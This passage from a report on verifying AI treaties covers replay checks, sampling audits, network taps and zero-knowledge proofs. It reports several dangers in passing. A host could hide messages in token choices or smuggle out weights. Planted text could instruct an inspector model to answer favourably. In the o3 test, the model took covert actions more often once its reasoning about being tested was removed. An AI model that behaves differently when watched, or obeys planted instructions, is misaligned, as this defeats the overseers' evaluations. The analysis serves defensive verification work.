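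The results were weaker when the threshold had to allow for two types of GPU. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap could not reliably reveal a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, or a fault that replaced 1% of tokens with a random choice between the top two. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect both when the inspector used the same setup as the host. Giving more weight to rare large gaps also helped. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) similarly warns that differences in measuring geometry between the template and the candidate warhead could raise error rates. In both fields, a threshold loose enough to allow for all honest variation will also let some small frauds through.

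### Exact replay

Any tolerance also gives the host some freedom to cheat within it. It could hide a message in its choices between nearly equal tokens, or run undeclared work alongside the declared work and blame the numerical differences on rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tries to remove the tolerance. Most of the apparent noise, Cankaya found, is not random at all. Repeated runs matched in every bit when five things stayed the same:

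- the type of GPU
- the exact weights
- the way the host divides the model among GPUs
- the software versions
- the number of requests in each batch.

The experiments covered Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models, all on NVIDIA GPUs. The exceptions came from a few routines for compressed weights, in which parallel additions finish in an unpredictable order. Kimi-K2-Thinking was one of the models affected.

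Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates GPU rounding on ordinary processors. In one test on part of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. An inspector might therefore be able to check a host's records without owning the same GPUs.

Other work from 2026 gives this mixed support. *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical outputs in every run on one type of GPU, with a loss of about 2% in speed, but none between an A100 and an H100, two generations of NVIDIA chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that removes such differences across three generations, but only for the model's linear layers. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses whole numbers to avoid rounding differences and reports the same result on two families of ordinary processor.

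However, *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) found that 4 of 20 repeated GPU runs differed from the first run. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists many more settings to record than Cankaya does, and warns that even a full record does not guarantee a match. An honest host could fail an exact-match test because of one unrecorded setting, so an agreement would need rules for repeating failed checks.

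Inspectors would not have to re-run everything. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records are false and 3,200 are checked, the chance of finding at least one false record is about 96%. Cankaya estimates that the arithmetic for checking a daily sample of this size would keep about three server processors busy, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. Imitating the GPUs' rounding would take at least ten times as much computation, which is still a small amount. But if only one record in a million were false, 3,200 checks would find a false record only about 0.3% of the time. Sampling therefore works well for catching systematic cheating, but it is poorly suited to enforcing a rule that a single forbidden answer would break.

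A cryptographic proof could replace the re-run, so the inspector's computer would not need the weights, but generating one is much slower. In a trial with Llama-2-70B reported in *Seal, Then Sample*, registering the model took 5.4 hours and a single inference with its proof took 13.9 hours, although checking the proof took only 46 seconds. The proof covered just 5 of the computation's 163 parts. If those parts were chosen at random, a host that falsified one of the 163 would escape detection about 97% of the time.

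### Checking how the host trained a model

All of these methods check the answers of a finished model. Shavit's 2023 proposal was an early attempt to check training. Software built into each AI chip would save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments and record the copy's hash. The host would keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, settings and intermediate weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and for each hash they found, the host would have to produce a transcript that led to the matching weights. The two sides would then verify the transcript without revealing its contents to the inspectors.

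Shavit estimated that in a world with 10 million AI chips, about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of 10^25 arithmetic operations within 30 days of its end. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

Checking the transcripts has proved harder than the staffing. Shavit acknowledged that training is not perfectly reproducible and repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggested re-running only parts of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, but called such a facility "a tall order". A year later, Baker and colleagues wrote that detecting code and data a host has designed to pass a partial re-run was still an open problem. Cankaya's exact replay covers only inference. Training can involve more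 additions that finish in an unpredictable order, although developers can use fixed-order alternatives.

### Measuring agreed properties

Other AI checks resemble attribute checks because they test whether an agreed quantity is above or below a limit. One such quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would restrict the scale of training. Inspectors could verify such a limit by counting the host's chips, confirming how much chip time its declared work used, and checking that too little remained for a forbidden run.

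A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, 15,000 remain unexplained. By Shavit's figures, training GPT-3 would take about 3,640 H100 chip-days at full speed, and training PaLM, a larger Google model from 2022, about 29,600. The unexplained chip-days could hide four runs the size of GPT-3 or half of one the size of PaLM. The accuracy of the accounting determines how small a run the agreement can realistically forbid.

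Even with perfect accounting, a compute limit would weaken over time in a way that a plutonium threshold does not, because the compute needed for a given ability falls as training methods improve, while plutonium's physical properties stay the same. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a run below the limit could eventually produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. Models can also gain abilities by using more computation at inference, without a new training run. A host could therefore comply with the limit and still obtain the abilities it was meant to prevent, just as a fake warhead can fall within a wide attribute range.

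Inspectors might instead check only whether a data centre is training models or running them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power consumption would reveal this if a state was trying to disguise its work. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough for text but too slow for a large training run spread over many groups. This limit would not stop the host from running an unapproved model it had trained elsewhere.

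An agreement could also set a maximum score on tests of dangerous abilities. The score would mean little if the tests missed an important danger, and Scher and Thiergart say the science of such evaluations is still in its early stages. Checking several properties together makes evasion harder, as it does with warheads. In one of Shavit's examples, a model given more than a set amount of one type of coding training would not be allowed to exceed a given score on a given test.

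### Inspector models

Some properties are hard to measure as a number, such as whether a program does what its owner claims. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) proposes that an AI model examine the host's files inside a protected part of a computer and answer the inspector's questions. The model may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". With four possible replies, each answer reveals at most 2 bits of information, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits, far too few to reconstruct a model's weights. The restriction limits what the inspector learns, much as the red or green light on an information barrier does.

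Rowstron tested the system on 21 published research programs. Two of the questions were whether the code implemented the accompanying paper and whether the paper's results came from that code. When the inspector's side had the wrong paper, the final verdict on both was always "no". With the right paper, five verdicts were not the expected "yes", but they appeared correct when checked.

Three other questions were about code quality and did not depend on the paper, yet 18 of the 63 verdicts changed between the two rounds. Rowstron thought these were mostly borderline cases. That much inconsistency would be hard to accept in a treaty, where an unfavourable verdict could become an accusation of cheating.

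The test only simulated the protected hardware, and it used a commercial model running elsewhere, so some of the code left the computer. A host could also plant text in its files that instructs the inspector model to give a favourable answer. Rowstron's system keeps a signed record of every file the model reads, which could expose the trick later but would not prevent it.

### Safety and copies

A matching hash shows that a model is the registered one but doesn't show whether it is safe, so someone has to evaluate the model before it can serve as a reference. Warhead inspectors similarly have to establish that their reference warhead is genuine. Inspectors could take the model from live service, as they might take a reference warhead from a deployed missile. This would help show that the evaluators had the right model, but it wouldn't show whether they had tested it well.

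Unlike warheads, AI models sometimes recognise an inspection and change their behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need access to a model's reasoning and internal workings. This is some of the information that a host would most want to protect, so the need for evidence conflicts with the need for secrecy even before anyone registers a hash.

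Model weights also differ from warheads because they can be easily copied. An inspector who watches a host dismantle a genuine warhead knows that this warhead is gone, but watching the host delete a file of weights doesn't reveal whether other copies exist. Shavit warns that a host could undetectably copy the weights of an illegally trained model and run them on consumer hardware. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the view that the risk from released weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

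Scher and Thiergart would try to keep the weights from leaving a closely watched data centre. This protection would have to be in place before the model was finished. Daley argues that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the host has trained and copied the model, they learn what happened too late for it to serve as a warning.

### Undeclared activity

Warhead confirmation starts with an object that the host has declared. It can be useful even if inspectors do not know how many other warheads exist, because each genuine warhead the host dismantles reduces the arsenal. But if an agreement bans training above some limit, one hidden run above it breaks the ban, however many declared runs pass inspection.

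Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The first is to check declared activity by confirming that models and outputs were produced as the host claims and have the required properties. The second is to rule out undeclared activity in both known and hidden data centres. Hash matching, re-execution and evaluation mainly help with the first task. Accounting for chip time helps with the second, but only for chips the inspector knows about.

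Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent sources of evidence for both tasks: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips. Shavit notes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and that governments might not be able to find some of them.

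Nuclear inspectors have mistakenly concentrated on declared sites. According to Baker's 2023 review, an early system for verifying non-proliferation repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities, and Iraq came close to building a weapon despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the system, and Baker knows of no major failure by the strongest version. He concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI could become as manageable as the nuclear ones, provided that governments prepare well in advance.

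### Is there a physical signal to measure?

Fujimoto and Benz are more doubtful, arguing that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, while AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they occur. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes the narrower objection that inspectors can measure uranium enrichment at a nuclear plant but would find no physical trace at a data centre that distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation.

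Computation leaves some physical evidence, although less direct than radiation. Inspectors can count chips and check their serial numbers, and instruments can measure the power that chips draw and the data they exchange. Rerunning the declared work gives a result that other experts can reproduce, and Cankaya argues that rounding errors can reveal which hardware and software the host used. Baker and colleagues suggest combining these signals, so that the declared work must be reproducible and must also add up to the total computing that the sensors indicate. They caution that many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

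This answers the narrower objection better than it answers Fujimoto and Benz. The signals can help establish how much computing took place and whether a declared model produced the recorded output, but they cannot show whether the model will cause harm. A radiation detector cannot show this about a warhead either, but it does not need to, because governments already agree that nuclear warheads are dangerous. The parties to an AI agreement would first have to agree on which models are dangerous.

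## Could rivals run these checks without exposing their models or trusting each other's chips?

Re-execution has to happen in an audit environment where the inspector can't copy anything and the host can't fake the result. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way to do this between hostile states. It assumes that each party is a government colluding with all of its companies and has some of the most capable hackers in the world. A popular account calls the design the "Glass Perimeter" because the boundary between the two sides' machines is glass fibre.

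Cankaya cites the warhead verification systems CIVET and TRIS as precedents for examining secrets in isolation and releasing only a conclusion. Those systems depended on a single machine that both parties would have to trust, and nobody has managed to authenticate such a machine. The new design is meant to work without one.

### Why the two sides would not share a chip

According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and failed with anything more complex than extremely simple chips. It may still be possible, but an AI chip is a much harder case than the equipment they worked on. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in the University of Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that a leading chip has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers. No known method can image them all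 without destroying the chip.

Nuclear specialists suggested letting the inspector take home one of several identical machines at random. This works less well for advanced chips because, as Harack and colleagues note, no known method can prove that two of them are identical. Random inspection could still deter a cheat who had to alter many chips, but it would not help much if one altered chip in the wrong place could expose everything.

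Cankaya therefore has each side rely only on processors it made or sourced itself. The parts that both sides must trust contain no processors.

### One request, from question to verdict

Suppose a user sends a question to a chatbot. It goes to a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips that can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables. The design would handle the request as follows:

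1. The question enters the pod and the answer leaves over the same cable. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, records both along with everything else on the cable.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in slices, without working out where one message ends and the next begins.
3. Only the hashes leave the building. The host recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
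4. The host stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list that matches the hashes to pieces of work.
5. Later, the inspector picks a random sample of hashes and sends it in over a one-way link.
6. The host puts the matching data into an audit environment inside its own building, with the weights and settings needed for a re-run. If the data is missing or doesn't produce the recorded hash, the host has failed the check.
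7. At least three separately sourced groups of computers reassemble the request, re-execute it and test whether the agreement allowed it. The host trusts one group, the inspector trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.
8. The groups compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict leaves. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

If the check finds no problem, the verdict might contain only the hashes that the inspector asked about. The user's question never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The inspector can also recheck old records with better software, so a cheater would have to anticipate future tests.

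Re-execution needs fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to vouch for completely. Cankaya would pair them with a small, simple computer that its owner trusts. This computer sends the inputs to the AI chip but withholds the recorded answer, then compares the chip's output with that answer itself. A tampered chip would therefore have no access to the answer it would need to forge. This protects the re-run better than the judgement that follows, because when an inspector model decides whether a use was allowed, there is no recorded answer to withhold. For that step, the design has to rely on the groups checking one another.

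### Watching the cables

The simplest optical splitter is made of glass fibres fused so that light entering one divides between two. It has no electronics in which to hide anything. Either side can examine it under a microscope, or swap it out and take it to a laboratory. A splitter on the outgoing cable gives the host an exact copy of what the inspector receives.

The light could carry more than the agreed message, for example in its timing. The host's equipment therefore receives each message and sends it again with fresh light on its own schedule. This could let the host alter the message, so another splitter returns a copy to the inspector's device, which checks that nothing has changed.

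*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same idea to a gateway for a whole data centre. The gateway hashes the contents of all traffic in and out, and overwrites parts of the network messages that could carry hidden information. Some of those parts must contain random numbers, and a party that chose the numbers could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway only collects evidence, so an audit environment would still have to check it.

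### How many records to check

The earlier sampling formula also applies to audits, with p as the non-compliant share of the records and n as the number checked:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of records are non-compliant, 300 checks find at least one with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If 0.1% are, reaching 90% takes about 2,300 checks. The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so a huge data centre needs no more checks than a small one.

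If an inspector finds no violations in n checks, setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n on p, the share of records that are non-compliant. After 10,000 clean checks, the inspector can be 95% confident that this share is less than 0.03%.

That can still be a large number. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.03% of those is about 5 million. But a host that keeps cheating has to escape every audit. If 0.01% of its records are non-compliant and the inspector checks 3,000 a day, the chance of catching it is 26% on the first day and 95% within ten days. Cankaya relies on this deterrence, which works when the chance of detection multiplied by what the host would lose if caught exceeds the expected gain.

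These figures hold only if every check is reliable. If 1% of records are non-compliant and a check detects a non-compliant record only half the time, the chance that 300 checks find at least one falls from 95% to 78%.

They also assume that every workload leaves a record. The taps capture only data that crosses the pod's boundary, so they would miss work that stays inside until someone tried to get the results out. Cankaya also suggests a test in which the inspector fills a machine's memory with random data and then demands pieces of it back at short notice. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly enough, its memory has no room for anything else. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and filling its disks would take hours, so inspectors could do this only occasionally. Nobody has yet shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from that of the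 server next to it. The design doesn't cover data centres that the inspector doesn't know about.

### A neutral data centre or secure chips

Harack and colleagues propose checking in a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The host would commit to its data at home with a hash, then send the data to the neutral centre for testing. Both sides would see the results, and the centre would verifiably delete the data afterwards. Several neutral centres in different countries could provide independent checks in a dispute.

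A few shared centres would be easier to guard than an audit environment in every monitored data centre, since each environment is another place where secrets could leak. But the host would have to send its model weights off site, and a government may refuse to do that with its best models, however secure the centres are. Cankaya prefers to keep the data on site but leaves the choice open.

The neutral centre would use confidential computing, a security feature of NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips that hides code and data from whoever operates the machine. The chip uses an internal secret key to sign a statement of which software is running, so a remote party can check it. Harack and colleagues also describe using the feature in the host's own data centre to produce the hashes, instead of network taps or alongside them.

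Confidential computing is available now, but both sides would have to trust the manufacturer, and NVIDIA's promised protection for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. That is a serious gap when the host is a state that holds the chips. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that confidential computing may not be robust enough for agreements between states, and would add inspections and continuous monitoring. Designing new security features into AI chips would take several years.

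### Zero-knowledge proofs of AI computations

A zero-knowledge proof would make the audit environment unnecessary, because the host could keep its data and send only the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how such proofs work. The host commits to its weights and writes the model's computation as equations in a restricted form of whole-number arithmetic. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, in which each result is a long sum of products. A procedure called sumcheck can verify a sum of 2^n terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. The inspector issues a random challenge each round, and a host that started with a false total will almost certainly fail. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the host proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

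Checking a proof takes milliseconds to seconds. Producing one is slow because the proof must cover every intermediate value as well as the final answer. In one system, proving a single fine-tuning step (a small update to a finished model) for a model with 7 billion weights used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The work fitted on one chip only because the system handled one layer at a time.

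Xia and colleagues collected results from several systems:

| System | What it proves | Model size (weights) | Speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| DeepProve (2026) | A whole generated text | 124 million | Up to 174 tokens a minute | Ordinary processors |
| VeriLoRA (2026) | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds | One A100 GPU |
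| Attestable (2026) | Generated text | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |

Proving a fine-tuning step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The start-up Attestable produced proofs about 20 times faster per token than zkLLM did, for a model more than twice the size, although part of the gain presumably comes from the newer chip. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable's system handles up to 16,000 tokens of context, while the model can handle 256,000. Attestable has not said which proof system it uses, which an inspector would need to know before relying on its proofs.

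Even slow proofs are useful if only a sample of requests has to be proved. At zkLLM's speed, one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of the example fleet, could prove enough requests each day to show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.028% were non-compliant. For a model 100 times larger, the same audit would need about 1,000 GPUs. That estimate assumes that GPU time per proof grows with the square root of model size, a pattern that zkLLM's tests support only up to 13 billion weights.

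Most of these systems are also limited to proving computations on a whole-number version of the model, whose results differ slightly from what the GPU computed. An inspector could therefore confirm that an answer is plausible for the registered model, but could not match it bit for bit. Reproducing GPU rounding inside a proof is an open problem.

### Proving how a model was trained

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposed a way to prove training that would also account for GPU rounding. Before training, the host would publish hashes of its data, starting weights and training plan. At every training step, it would publish hashes of intermediate results. The inspector would then pick a step, and the host would re-run it and prove that a random sample of the numbers was correct.

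The sampling formula applies here too. If 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, a sample of 4,605 will miss all of them less than once in 10^20 attempts. If only 0.01% are wrong, a sample of that size will miss them all about 63% of the time.

Checking samples this way is far cheaper than proving a whole training run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that it would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, mostly because the chips would have to do their additions in a fixed order. An earlier estimate was that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. The proposal still needs trusted hardware, because unless inspectors also have taps on the network between the machines, the host could publish consistent hashes for a training run that never took place.

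The 2 to 10% figure is a projection that nobody has measured on a full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months and list thirteen open problems. They think the riskiest is proving backpropagation (the calculation of how to adjust each weight) at a useful scale. If they hit a fundamental obstacle there, they would have to redesign the protocol. The first version also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that use only some of their weights for each token, both increasingly important in frontier AI.

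All of these designs also depend on cryptography remaining secure. Researchers have broken widely used hash functions, including MD5 and SHA-1, by constructing two different files with the same hash. A host that could do this with an agreement's hash function could prepare two versions of a record, commit to one and later present the other. Proof systems may be easier to repair, since Xia and colleagues note that designers can often change the commitment method and keep the rest.

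### Leaks and false alarms

Secrets are much easier to protect behind an information barrier for warheads than in an audit environment for AI. The punched-card template holds 512 bits, and the equipment performs one fixed calculation on it. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, more than 12 billion times as much. The audit computers must also be programmable, because the rules and tests will change, and programmable machines can be attacked in more ways.

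Cankaya hopes to contain this risk by isolating the computers, keeping their output very small and making the groups as different as possible, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. The audit environment might fit into three server racks, which guards could watch far more closely than a whole data centre. But much less leakage would be tolerable than in a data centre, and Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter.

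A computer working secretly for the inspector could leak information by giving a wrong answer on purpose, which would stop the verdict from leaving. The inspector could learn one bit from the missing verdict. This is far too slow for copying weights, but it could be enough to answer a specific question about them. Cankaya proposes agreeing in advance on how many faults are acceptable and investigating if there are more.

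The host might also try to smuggle information out. Cankaya and colleagues say the tolerance in re-execution is by far the largest remaining opening in their gateway. In the worst case, a host with 200,000 GPUs could use it to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The design therefore depends heavily on progress towards exact replay.

Innocent faults can look like cheating. Cankaya and colleagues use failure rates from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. Statistical checks add false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, as in the tests of token gaps, 3,000 checks of honest records would flag about 30. If the inspector treated every fault or false alarm as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if the parties got used to dismissing them, a cheat could pass off real violations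 as malfunctions.

Cankaya would test the system beforehand to learn what usually causes false alarms. The parties would also agree on a series of increasingly revealing investigations that must end by finding either a technical error or malice. Cankaya leaves the details of those investigations to the negotiators. The British-American dismantlement exercise suggests that agreeing on them will be difficult, since the two allies lost confidence in each other over how to justify rejecting a device.

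### Cost and progress

Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. It should also be deployable within weeks or months, so the design uses existing types of component and can be added to data centres already in operation. No one has built the complete system, so these targets are untested.

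Some of the parts already exist. Stock exchanges and armed forces use network taps, and the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse installed 60 devices to record its trading traffic. Researchers have turned a programmable network switch into a device that removes hidden messages from traffic. Cankaya's program for imitating GPU rounding still needs to be much faster.

Monitoring training would be harder than monitoring inference. The chips in a training run exchange far more data, so the inspector would need either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on its fastest internal cables. Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work reliably at those speeds.

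The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect purpose-built hardware to reach that speed, and estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.
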